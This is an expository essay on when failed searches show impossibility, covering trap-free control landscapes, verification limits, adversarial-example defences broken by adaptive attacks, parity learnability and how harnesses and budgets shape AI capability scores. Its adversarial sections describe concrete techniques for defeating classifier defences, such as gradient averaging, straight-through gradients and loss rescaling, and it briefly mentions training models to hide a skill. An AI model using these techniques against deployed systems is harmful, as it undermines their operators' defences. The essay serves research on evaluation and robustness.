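Researchers can also prove that a landscape has no traps. Russell, Vuglar and Rabitz (2017) did this in *Control landscapes for a class of non-linear dynamical systems* for systems whose state changes over time in response to a control signal, as a vehicle responds to its steering. The search is for a signal that brings the system to a chosen goal at a fixed time, and the objective is the distance between the final state and the goal.

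Their theorem makes three assumptions.

- Some signal takes the system from its starting state to any other state in the time allowed.
- Whatever the current signal, small changes to it can move the final state in every direction.
- The signal can be any smooth function of time.

Under these assumptions there are no false minima. If the final state is not at the goal, moving it in some direction would bring it closer. The second assumption guarantees that some small change to the signal moves the final state in that direction, so the search has not reached a minimum.

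Russell and colleagues then generated 100 random two-dimensional systems that satisfied the assumptions. They chose ten goals for each system and ran a gradient search from ten starting signals for each goal, for 10,000 runs in total. In 96% of them the search reached the goal directly. Another 2% ran out of time while still making slow progress, and 2% stopped at the limits of numerical precision. For each run that stopped short, they tried small random changes to the signal, and these always brought the final state closer to the goal.

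The runs alone would be weak evidence that traps are impossible. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the share of starts that end in a trap, and only for systems and starts like those tested. For any single system, which had 100 runs, the bound would be 3%. The theorem covers every smooth signal and every system that satisfies the assumptions, including those that nobody simulated.

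But the theorem gives no indication of how long a search will take. It is worded as a guarantee that gradient ascent converges, yet Russell and colleagues admit in the proof that convergence needs further conditions. The search usually reached the goal in the runs, which also show that slow progress and rounding can stop it even without traps. The theorem also does not cover equipment that can produce only a limited range of signals. In earlier work on quantum systems, such limits typically determined whether traps appeared.

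### The limits of proof

Proofs can take a long time to compute, but better methods can shorten it. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, the problems took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. On the networks in the 60,000-problem test, many problems remained unsolved after more than 16 minutes.

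A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program when it runs, because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is 0.3, so we can prove that a program that adds them never outputs more than 0.3. In standard double precision, however, the program outputs 0.30000000000000004. Interval methods can guard against rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. They must also allow for rounding in the system under test, which can differ from one computer to another.

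Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules slightly. This changed the problem, so one verifier could correctly prove that the original property held while another correctly found a counterexample to the looser version. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the rules exactly. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the verifier still received full points, but its answer did not count against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

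A certificate also covers only the model and search space it was computed for. One set of competition problems tests whether classifiers still recognise indoor objects when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN verified 93 of the 100 networks, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so a verified network could still fail when somebody nudges the camera. Another set tests the stability of a small drone's controller. The designers replaced the equations of the drone's flight with a neural network trained to approximate them, because verifiers handle such networks more easily. α,β-CROWN verified 68 of the 80 problems and found counterexamples to the other 12. The 68 proofs apply to the approximation, and extending them to the drone would require a separate bound on how far its flight can differ from the network's predictions.

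## What happened when failed attacks on image classifiers were taken as proof of robustness?

An *adversarial example* is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In a common test, the attacker may change each of a pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, which they usually test by running a gradient search for adversarial examples. If the search finds few, they report that the defence works. Between 2018 and 2022, several teams re-examined published defences and found adversarial examples that the original searches had missed, in some cases for every image tested. Some newer defences have failed in the same way.

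### How failed searches become a robustness score

The standard search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a version of gradient descent that raises the classifier's loss while keeping each pixel's change within a limit. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The search starts at the original image or at a random point close to it. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

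Researchers then report the *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. If the classifier labels all 100 test images correctly and the attack changes the labels of 40, the robust accuracy is 60%. Each of the other 60 is a null result. Some may have adversarial examples that the search missed, so the true figure could be lower than 60% but not higher.

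A defence can raise this score by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the search to find. If it only makes them harder to find, it lowers the detection probability, q, so the failed search is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

### Masked gradients in 2018

A classifier has *masked gradients* if its gradients are no use for finding adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for this problem in nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers claimed their methods worked even against an attacker with full access to the network, but none proved it. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partially.

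Their attack on Defense-GAN was only partly successful, working on 45% of images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that all seven methods were circumvented, which is true only if this partial success counts. Another of the seven detected adversarial examples, and its designers had not intended it as a defence.

Some defences mask gradients because their output changes in jumps. *Thermometer encoding* replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.62 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. Most small changes in brightness leave the row unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The designers combined this with *adversarial training*, which means training a network to label adversarial examples correctly. They reported a robust accuracy of 80% against their own attack.

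Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy. They then ran the network as normal but computed the gradient as if each jump were a gradual ramp, and accuracy fell to 30%. An earlier network with adversarial training but no encoding kept 47% accuracy under their attacks, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. Its designers had trained it against their own weaker attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

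Other defences use randomness, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with a small set of fixed resizings, which left it 32.8% accurate. They dismissed an attack on a larger range of resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings instead of trying every one, and the accuracy fell to 0.0%.

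A long chain of calculations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. PixelDefend changes an image to make it more likely according to a second network, then passes it to the classifier. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and described computing gradients through the whole process as too difficult. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

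### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests that the search is at fault |
|---|---|
| One large step finds more adversarial examples than many small steps | Many steps should do better, so the search is probably stuck at a local minimum |
| An attack without access to the network beats one with full access | An attacker with full access can use every method that the other attacker can |
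| Some images survive an attack that allows unlimited changes | Without a limit, the attacker can turn the image into anything, so every classifier should fail |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none | Useful gradients should lead the search to them |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | A larger limit allows everything that the smaller one did, and more |

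The thermometer designers' own results contained one of these signs. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the defended network left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list of signs may not cover every case of masked gradients.

### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Testing improved after 2018. Hardly any new defences in 2017 had faced an *adaptive attack*, one designed for the particular defence, but nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result does not estimate the failure rate across the field. But they reported on every defence they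 picked, including any that turned out to fail in similar ways.

They needed no new techniques, so they blamed the way researchers tested defences. For example, researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen, *k-winners-take-all*, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down. The designers intended this to make the gradient useless. They reported accuracies after attacks of 20 to 40 steps of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

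Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the few adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. When they plotted the loss near an image, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient at one point applied only to the stretch it was on. They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, the accuracies were 0% and 0.16%.

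An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd* proposed another defence, which adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift in a suspicious way. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier mislabels with unusually high confidence, and the detector picks these out. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, or 10% in a more elaborate version. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, it caught none. More steps towards the original objective would not have helped, because that objective rewarded the unusually high confidence that the detector was built to detect.

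Tramèr and colleagues do not conclude that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. Some version of them may improve robustness, but anyone claiming that it does needs to test it against a strong attack.

### Planting an adversarial example

In the re-examinations, researchers showed that a search was weak by building a stronger one, which takes skill and time. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to test the search directly. They give it a *positive control*, a case with a known solution, and check whether it finds that solution.

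1. Take the defended network and remove its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the image well inside the allowed limit, and one or more copies exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to label the inner copies 0 and the copies at the limit 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image, which has the label 0. Every copy at the limit is an adversarial example, so a solution certainly exists.
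5. Run a random search with about the same number of tries, to check that the planted solution is not too easy to find.

The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

They applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. (These thirteen overlap with the earlier groups. They include thermometer encoding and at least five of Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen, so the counts should not be added together.)

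One of the two newly broken defences had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but its designers' attack scored only 0.04, missing the planted solution 96% of the time. The cause was a programming error that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defence, with a reported accuracy of 99%, included a detector that the original attack ignored. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the accuracy to below 12%.

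The score estimates q for planted solutions. If real adversarial examples are as easy to find as planted ones, a failed attack with a score of 0.04 reduces the odds that an image has an adversarial example by only 4%, while a failed attack with a score of 0.95 reduces them by 95%.

Real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the planted examples were too easy to find, since even random search found more than 75% of them. In the other, the attack worked, but the designers had used it wrongly. They set it to move each image away from the label the classifier had given, even when that label was already wrong, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network never mislabels the unaltered image.

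Failing the test proves that a defence's evaluation is unreliable, but not that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, even though they broke the defences. A good attack can also fail a test that is too hard. All thirteen defences turned out to be breakable, so the results do not show how often the test would reject the evaluation of a defence that works.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested optimisers on a language model, using only cases guaranteed to have a solution. The best optimiser solved 11.1% of them within the stated limits.

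### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually compare defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed to need no tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it. The set consists of a random search and three gradient methods, two of which are improved versions of PGD. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack to score defences. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ranking lists 98 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, for the most common test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

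Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 classifiers, the accuracy was more than 10% lower.

One problem Croce and Hein corrected was caused by the scale of the classifier's scores. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5 points, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every image's label unchanged, but the lead becomes 500 and the factor becomes about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although the classifier is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein found a published model where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work. They replaced the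 loss with one that does not depend on the scale of the scores. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a similar rounding problem in classifiers that read marks on ballot papers, which a modified version of Croce and Hein's loss solved.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, so passing it does not prove that a defence is robust. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives each class a "dummy" partner. A network for ten classes has twenty outputs, and if the dummy for "cat" has the highest score, the system still answers "cat". Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. AutoAttack tries to push the score for cat below at least one other score. It can do so by lowering cat to 3, but the dummy then has the highest score and the answer is still "cat". A successful attack has to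 bring both cat and its dummy below the score for dog.

Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores. It reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. A test with a planted solution might have missed the problem if the tester had replaced the twenty outputs with an ordinary two-way layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise testers to keep the defence's kind of decision rule.

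Masked gradients also remain a problem for defences that purify images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work showing that the software for one family of these defences computed the wrong gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that purify an image by compressing and reconstructing it. One did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed against other attacks, a clear case of masking. Another, which produces more realistic images, lost little accuracy under any of the tailored attacks. Attacks on this second defence worked best, or nearly best, when they used the true gradient, as expected if nothing is masked. At twice the usual limit, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, which suggests some masking.

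The same mistake has appeared in research on privacy. In a *model inversion attack*, someone tries to reconstruct a classifier's training images from the classifier itself. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers had kept using fixed attacks and settings to test defences that change the gradients. After simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

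Nobody has a test that works for every new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models can develop such attacks on their own, and describes the task as hard but not intractable.

### Defences that have held up

Adversarial training has withstood attempts to break it. The 2018 version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, which was consistent with its designers' claims. The designers had also checked for all five warning signs. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet defeated the method, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it had held up over time, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still called it robust in 2026.

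Many teams had a strong incentive to break the method and used different kinds of attack, so their results are much better evidence than one failed search. But attacks still succeeded on more than half of the images, and the 47% accuracy under attack is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The method is also hard to apply to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against types of change that were not part of the training.

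A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no change below a given size will alter the label. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences with provable claims from their study. A certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, so if a network has a certified accuracy of 30% and an attack leaves it at 47%, the true figure is between the two.

Croce and Hein noted that certified defences have had lower scores than adversarial training, as did Zimmermann and colleagues. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, argues that certification does not yet make a model secure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence satisfactorily combines a proof, practical robustness and scalability.

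## If a neural network fails to learn or show a skill, is the skill beyond it?

A neural network may fail at a task for three reasons. There may be no weights that would give a network of that design the skill. Such weights may exist, but training didn't find them. Or the trained network may have the skill, but the test didn't bring it out. A low score is consistent with all three, so each needs its own evidence.

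A network design can *express* a skill if some choice of weights makes the network perform it. The skill is *learnable* if training finds such weights in a reasonable time. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, training and attempts that testers use to bring out what a trained model can do.

### A small network that computes parity

*Parity* is the standard example of a skill that networks can express but often fail to learn. The task is to decide whether a row of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. In a harder version, only some positions count, and the network has to work out which positions those are from labelled examples.

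*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes a small network that computes any such parity. The version explained below is changed slightly so that it detects odd numbers.

1. Give each position that counts a weight of 1 and every other position a weight of 0. Each unit in the middle layer then receives s, the number of ones that count.
2. For each odd number k, use three ReLU units that compute max(0, s − k + ½), max(0, s − k) and max(0, s − k − ½).
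3. Multiply these by 2, −4 and 2 and add the results. The total is 1 if s = k, and 0 if s is any other whole number.
4. Add up the totals for all the odd numbers. The output is 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even.

For example, if s = 3, the units for k = 3 output ½, 0 and 0, and their weighted sum is 1. The units for k = 1 output 2½, 2 and 1½, and their weighted sum is 5 − 8 + 3 = 0. A row of 30 positions needs 15 groups of three, or 45 units. This network shows that the design can express parity.

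Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then tried to train networks on the same task. They randomly chose which positions count and used ten middle units per position, far more than the task requires. As the rows got longer, the networks were less accurate after the same number of training steps. At around 30 positions, they did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. Someone who saw only these runs might have concluded that the networks were too small.

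### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

The gradient is an average over many inputs. If the correct answers are +1 and −1 and the loss is the squared error, the answers affect the gradient only through one term. For each weight, this term is the average of a product, the correct answer times the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Training can therefore detect a parity only if the parity correlates with the way the output responds to the weights.

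Any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of positions 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of positions 1, 2 and 3 whenever position 3 is 0, and disagrees whenever it is 1, so they agree on exactly half the inputs. No single pattern of responses can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with each other, because the sum of its squared correlations with them is limited. With d positions, that limited sum is spread over 2ᵈ parities.

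Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let V be the average squared difference between the gradient for one randomly chosen parity and the average gradient over all parities. Let G be a limit on how strongly the output responds to the weights. Then

V ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

With 30 positions, 2ᵈ is about 1.07 billion, so the gradients for different parities typically differ by no more than G/32,768. Training normally estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the random error for a batch of m examples is roughly G/√m. A batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, to make the error as small as that difference.

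Training therefore goes much the same way whichever positions count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not think false minima or saddle points cause the failure. Their bound applies to any network and any starting point chosen without knowing the answer, so neither a larger network nor more restarts would solve the problem.

### What the bound leaves open

Simple algebra can find the positions quickly. Each labelled example is an equation that gives the parity of a sum of unknown zeros and ones. If the labels are correct, slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 30 unknowns. Gradient training failed to find the answer even though the data contained it.

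Even some forms of gradient training can learn parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had not proved that *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates each gradient from a few random examples, must fail. Their formal argument assumes that every gradient has a small arbitrary error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of positions). This requires carefully designed starting weights, which do not depend on the parity, and small batches, because averaging gradients over a large batch cancels most of the information from each example's label. But researchers normally start from random weights, so the result does not mean that an ordinary run will succeed.

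The proof in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (September 2026) has similar limits. It shows that when the width of ReLU networks grows in proportion to the number of inputs, gradient descent cannot learn everything the networks can express in polynomially many steps. The proof covers gradients computed from all the data at once but not stochastic methods. It is also a worst-case result, meaning there is always some target that gradient descent fails to learn in that many steps, though most targets may be easy. Such hard targets can exist even when the loss landscape is benign, with no false minima.

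Parity is also much easier when only a few positions matter. There are 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the limit on the typical difference between gradients rises from G/32,768 to about G/64. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a common type of network can learn functions of a few positions from rewards or from worked examples.

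Hints can help a network learn a task it would otherwise fail to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a parity of three positions that a model should not be able to learn from a limited number of examples. Revealing one bit of the answer leaves a parity of two, which the model can learn from the same number of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a network to report the parity of the slopes of lines in several pictures. With many pictures, the network made no progress when they trained it only on the final answer. It learned much faster when they also told it which way each line sloped, and they trained this version for 2,500 steps rather than 20,000.

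### Why transformers struggle with parity

A *transformer* is the type of network used in today's large language models. For each position in the input, its *attention* mechanism computes a weighted average of information from the other positions.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) describes how researchers changed their minds about whether transformers can express parity. In 2020, Hahn proved that under two formal models of attention, no transformer can compute parity for rows of every length. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built one that can. It uses layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position and breaks an assumption of Hahn's proof. The proof was correct but did not cover transformers as people build them. Chiang and Cholak also found that training did not reach their solution in practice.

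Hahn and Rofin explain why such solutions are hard to reach. In a row of 100 bits, changing one bit might move the average from 0.50 to 0.51, but it reverses the parity. A transformer that relies on averages has to magnify this difference, which also magnifies the effect of small changes to its weights.

They make this precise with *average sensitivity*, the average number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer. For a row of n bits, it is n for parity, roughly proportional to √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns only the first bit. Their theorem covers transformers whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers. Suppose such a transformer computes parity perfectly, with answers of +1 and −1, and its weights then change slightly at random. However small that change is, the average squared change in the output on long enough rows is at least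 about 1, the same as if every answer were replaced with 0. Almost all nearby weights therefore compute something else, so the solution is isolated.

Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on four functions using rows of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. For parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as the rows got longer. For the other three, the solutions were far less fragile, and length made little difference.

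These experiments also show that transformers can learn parity on short rows. With 25 bits, Hahn and Rofin averaged results over 39 successful runs, but they discarded runs that did not converge, so this number does not give a success rate. The parity depended on all 25 bits, so the networks did not have to discover a hidden subset, as they did in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiment. It is especially hard for transformers to learn a rule from short rows that also works on longer ones.

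The theorem describes the landscape for very long rows and does not prove that training must fail. Training can still reach a narrow valley from a wide range of starting points, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that they have not analysed how training moves through the landscape. They also studied only encoders, in which every position has access to the whole input. Most chatbots use decoders, in which each position has access only to what came before it.

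Later work has extended this explanation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that functions combining more bits require larger weights and more sharply curved minima. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler networks on noisy parity tasks. The transformers learned well from noisy data, but when the data offered a shortcut, they often failed to minimise the loss on complex functions. This may be because more varied data weaken the useful part of the gradient relative to the noise, but nobody has tested this explanation.

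Transformers struggle with parity when they must answer in one step, but letting them write down their working removes most of the difficulty. For the row 1011, a transformer can write the parity after each bit as 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays small however long the row is. Hahn and Rofin found that solutions with this kind of *scratchpad* remained robust for rows of around 300 bits.

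### Stopping too early

A training run can look hopeless when it is close to success. On the earlier objective (xy − 1)², a run that passed close to the saddle point seemed to make no progress for 100 steps. Tracking x and y as well as the objective reveals the progress. Starting from x = y = 0.01, with the same step size of 0.01, each step at first increases both numbers by about 2%.

| Steps | x and y | Objective |
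|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.004 |

After 100 steps, the objective has fallen by only 1%, but x and y are seven times as large as at the start.

Barak and colleagues found something similar in 2022 in networks trained on parities of a few positions. As *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) recounts, stochastic gradient descent can move gradually towards the right positions before the error suddenly falls. Hahn and Rofin saw the same kind of drop in their 25-bit runs, and the solution became fragile when the error dropped.

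A network can also learn a skill late in training, when its training loss is already low. Power and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks first memorised the sums in the training data but got new ones wrong, and only much later began to get the new ones right. This delayed learning is called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues later analysed a transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it used Fourier components, waves that repeat just as clock numbers do. It had learned a general method, so an earlier test would have underestimated what training could achieve.

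A network that reaches perfect training accuracy may never learn the right rule. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. On the remaining inputs, the transformers' answers followed simpler functions, with lower average sensitivity than the functions they were trained on.

When a curve is flat, the network may therefore be making progress that the curve doesn't show, or the curve may stay flat for longer than anyone can practically wait, as with random parities of 30 positions. Researchers who set a parity task know which positions count, so they can check whether the weights are moving towards them. For most skills, this check isn't available because nobody knows what the solution looks like inside the network.

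### One model, two scores

A trained model's weights are usually fixed during a test, but its score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. This effect can be large on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends partly on how many actions it uses compared with people.

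In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises old material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's organisers soon measured a larger difference with a newer model.

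ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results under two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table compares the harnesses at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

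| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7%, at about $26,000, and 99.9%, at about $19,000. The model did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The higher score shows whether the model can play these games well. The lower score reflects a limit of the model combined with the harness used to get it.

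Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but part of the improvement attributed to the new model came from the harness.

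### Sixty-eight open problems

The budget can matter as much as the harness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

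The result depended on the exact cost limit. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom first used those of an older, cheaper model. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. In the same run, Astra also solved a third problem for $405, but they recorded it as a failure because it cost more than the limit.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

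| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Their results are not a second benchmark score, because conditions varied and some problems got more attempts than others. But they show that one failed attempt at $300 was not enough to conclude that a problem was beyond the model.

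The Lean requirement may also hide some mathematical ability. An OpenAI model had earlier solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. Writing that proof in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test because the money ran out before the argument was fully formalised.

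### What papers report about their tests

Readers often cannot tell how hard researchers tried to bring out a skill. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. Testers can choose whether some recent models reason at length before answering. Only 21.2% of full papers on such models, and 2.2% of abstracts, reported this choice. *Frontier Lag* also estimates that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested.

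The models were also often out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare each paper's models with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give their test dates, so this figure relies on estimated dates. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

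The audit does not show that the papers' results are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and a newer model with reasoning switched on might fail at some of the same tasks. But a paper that tests a small model without tools and concludes that "AI cannot diagnose patients" makes a claim about many systems it did not test.

### When failure is evidence of inability

Some failures may still reflect a limit of the model rather than a flaw in the test. Inability becomes a more likely explanation if a model keeps failing after testers have given it suitable tools, a generous budget, several attempts and varied set-ups. If such failures did not count as evidence, no result could count against a claim that a model has some hidden skill.

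The Erdős problems provide this kind of evidence. Astra never solved 56 of them, despite making two to five complete attempts at each, 172 in total. This is fairly weak evidence about any single problem, since Astra would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time on a problem it could solve in one attempt out of three. But if all 56 had been that easy, 172 independent failures would have been practically impossible. Most of them must have been harder than that for Astra, at least with the tools and budgets Epoch AI gave it.

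Failure is also more informative when another model has succeeded under the same conditions. Astra's success on problem 74 proves that a model can solve it with Epoch AI's tools for less than $300. The other four models failed with the same tools and limit, so they didn't fail because the task was impossible. But each had only one attempt, and the set-up may have suited Astra better.

Someone else's success at a task does not prove that the test can detect the skill in a particular model. People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the Standard harness failed to reveal much of what Astra could do. A better check would use a skill the model is known to have. For example, researchers could teach a model a skill, train it not to show the skill, and see whether their elicitation recovers it. This would be like planting an adversarial example to test an attack on an image classifier.

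Testers can also train the model briefly on the task itself. If it still fails, that is further evidence that it was not close to having the skill, although the parity experiments show that the gradient training itself can be the cause of the failure. If it succeeds, the training may have taught it the skill instead of revealing one it already had.

Even strong evidence that a model can't do something applies only to that model and the conditions tested. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, including many in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra had failed all of Epoch AI's tests on 12 of those 17.

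## Does a failed fit refute the model being fitted?

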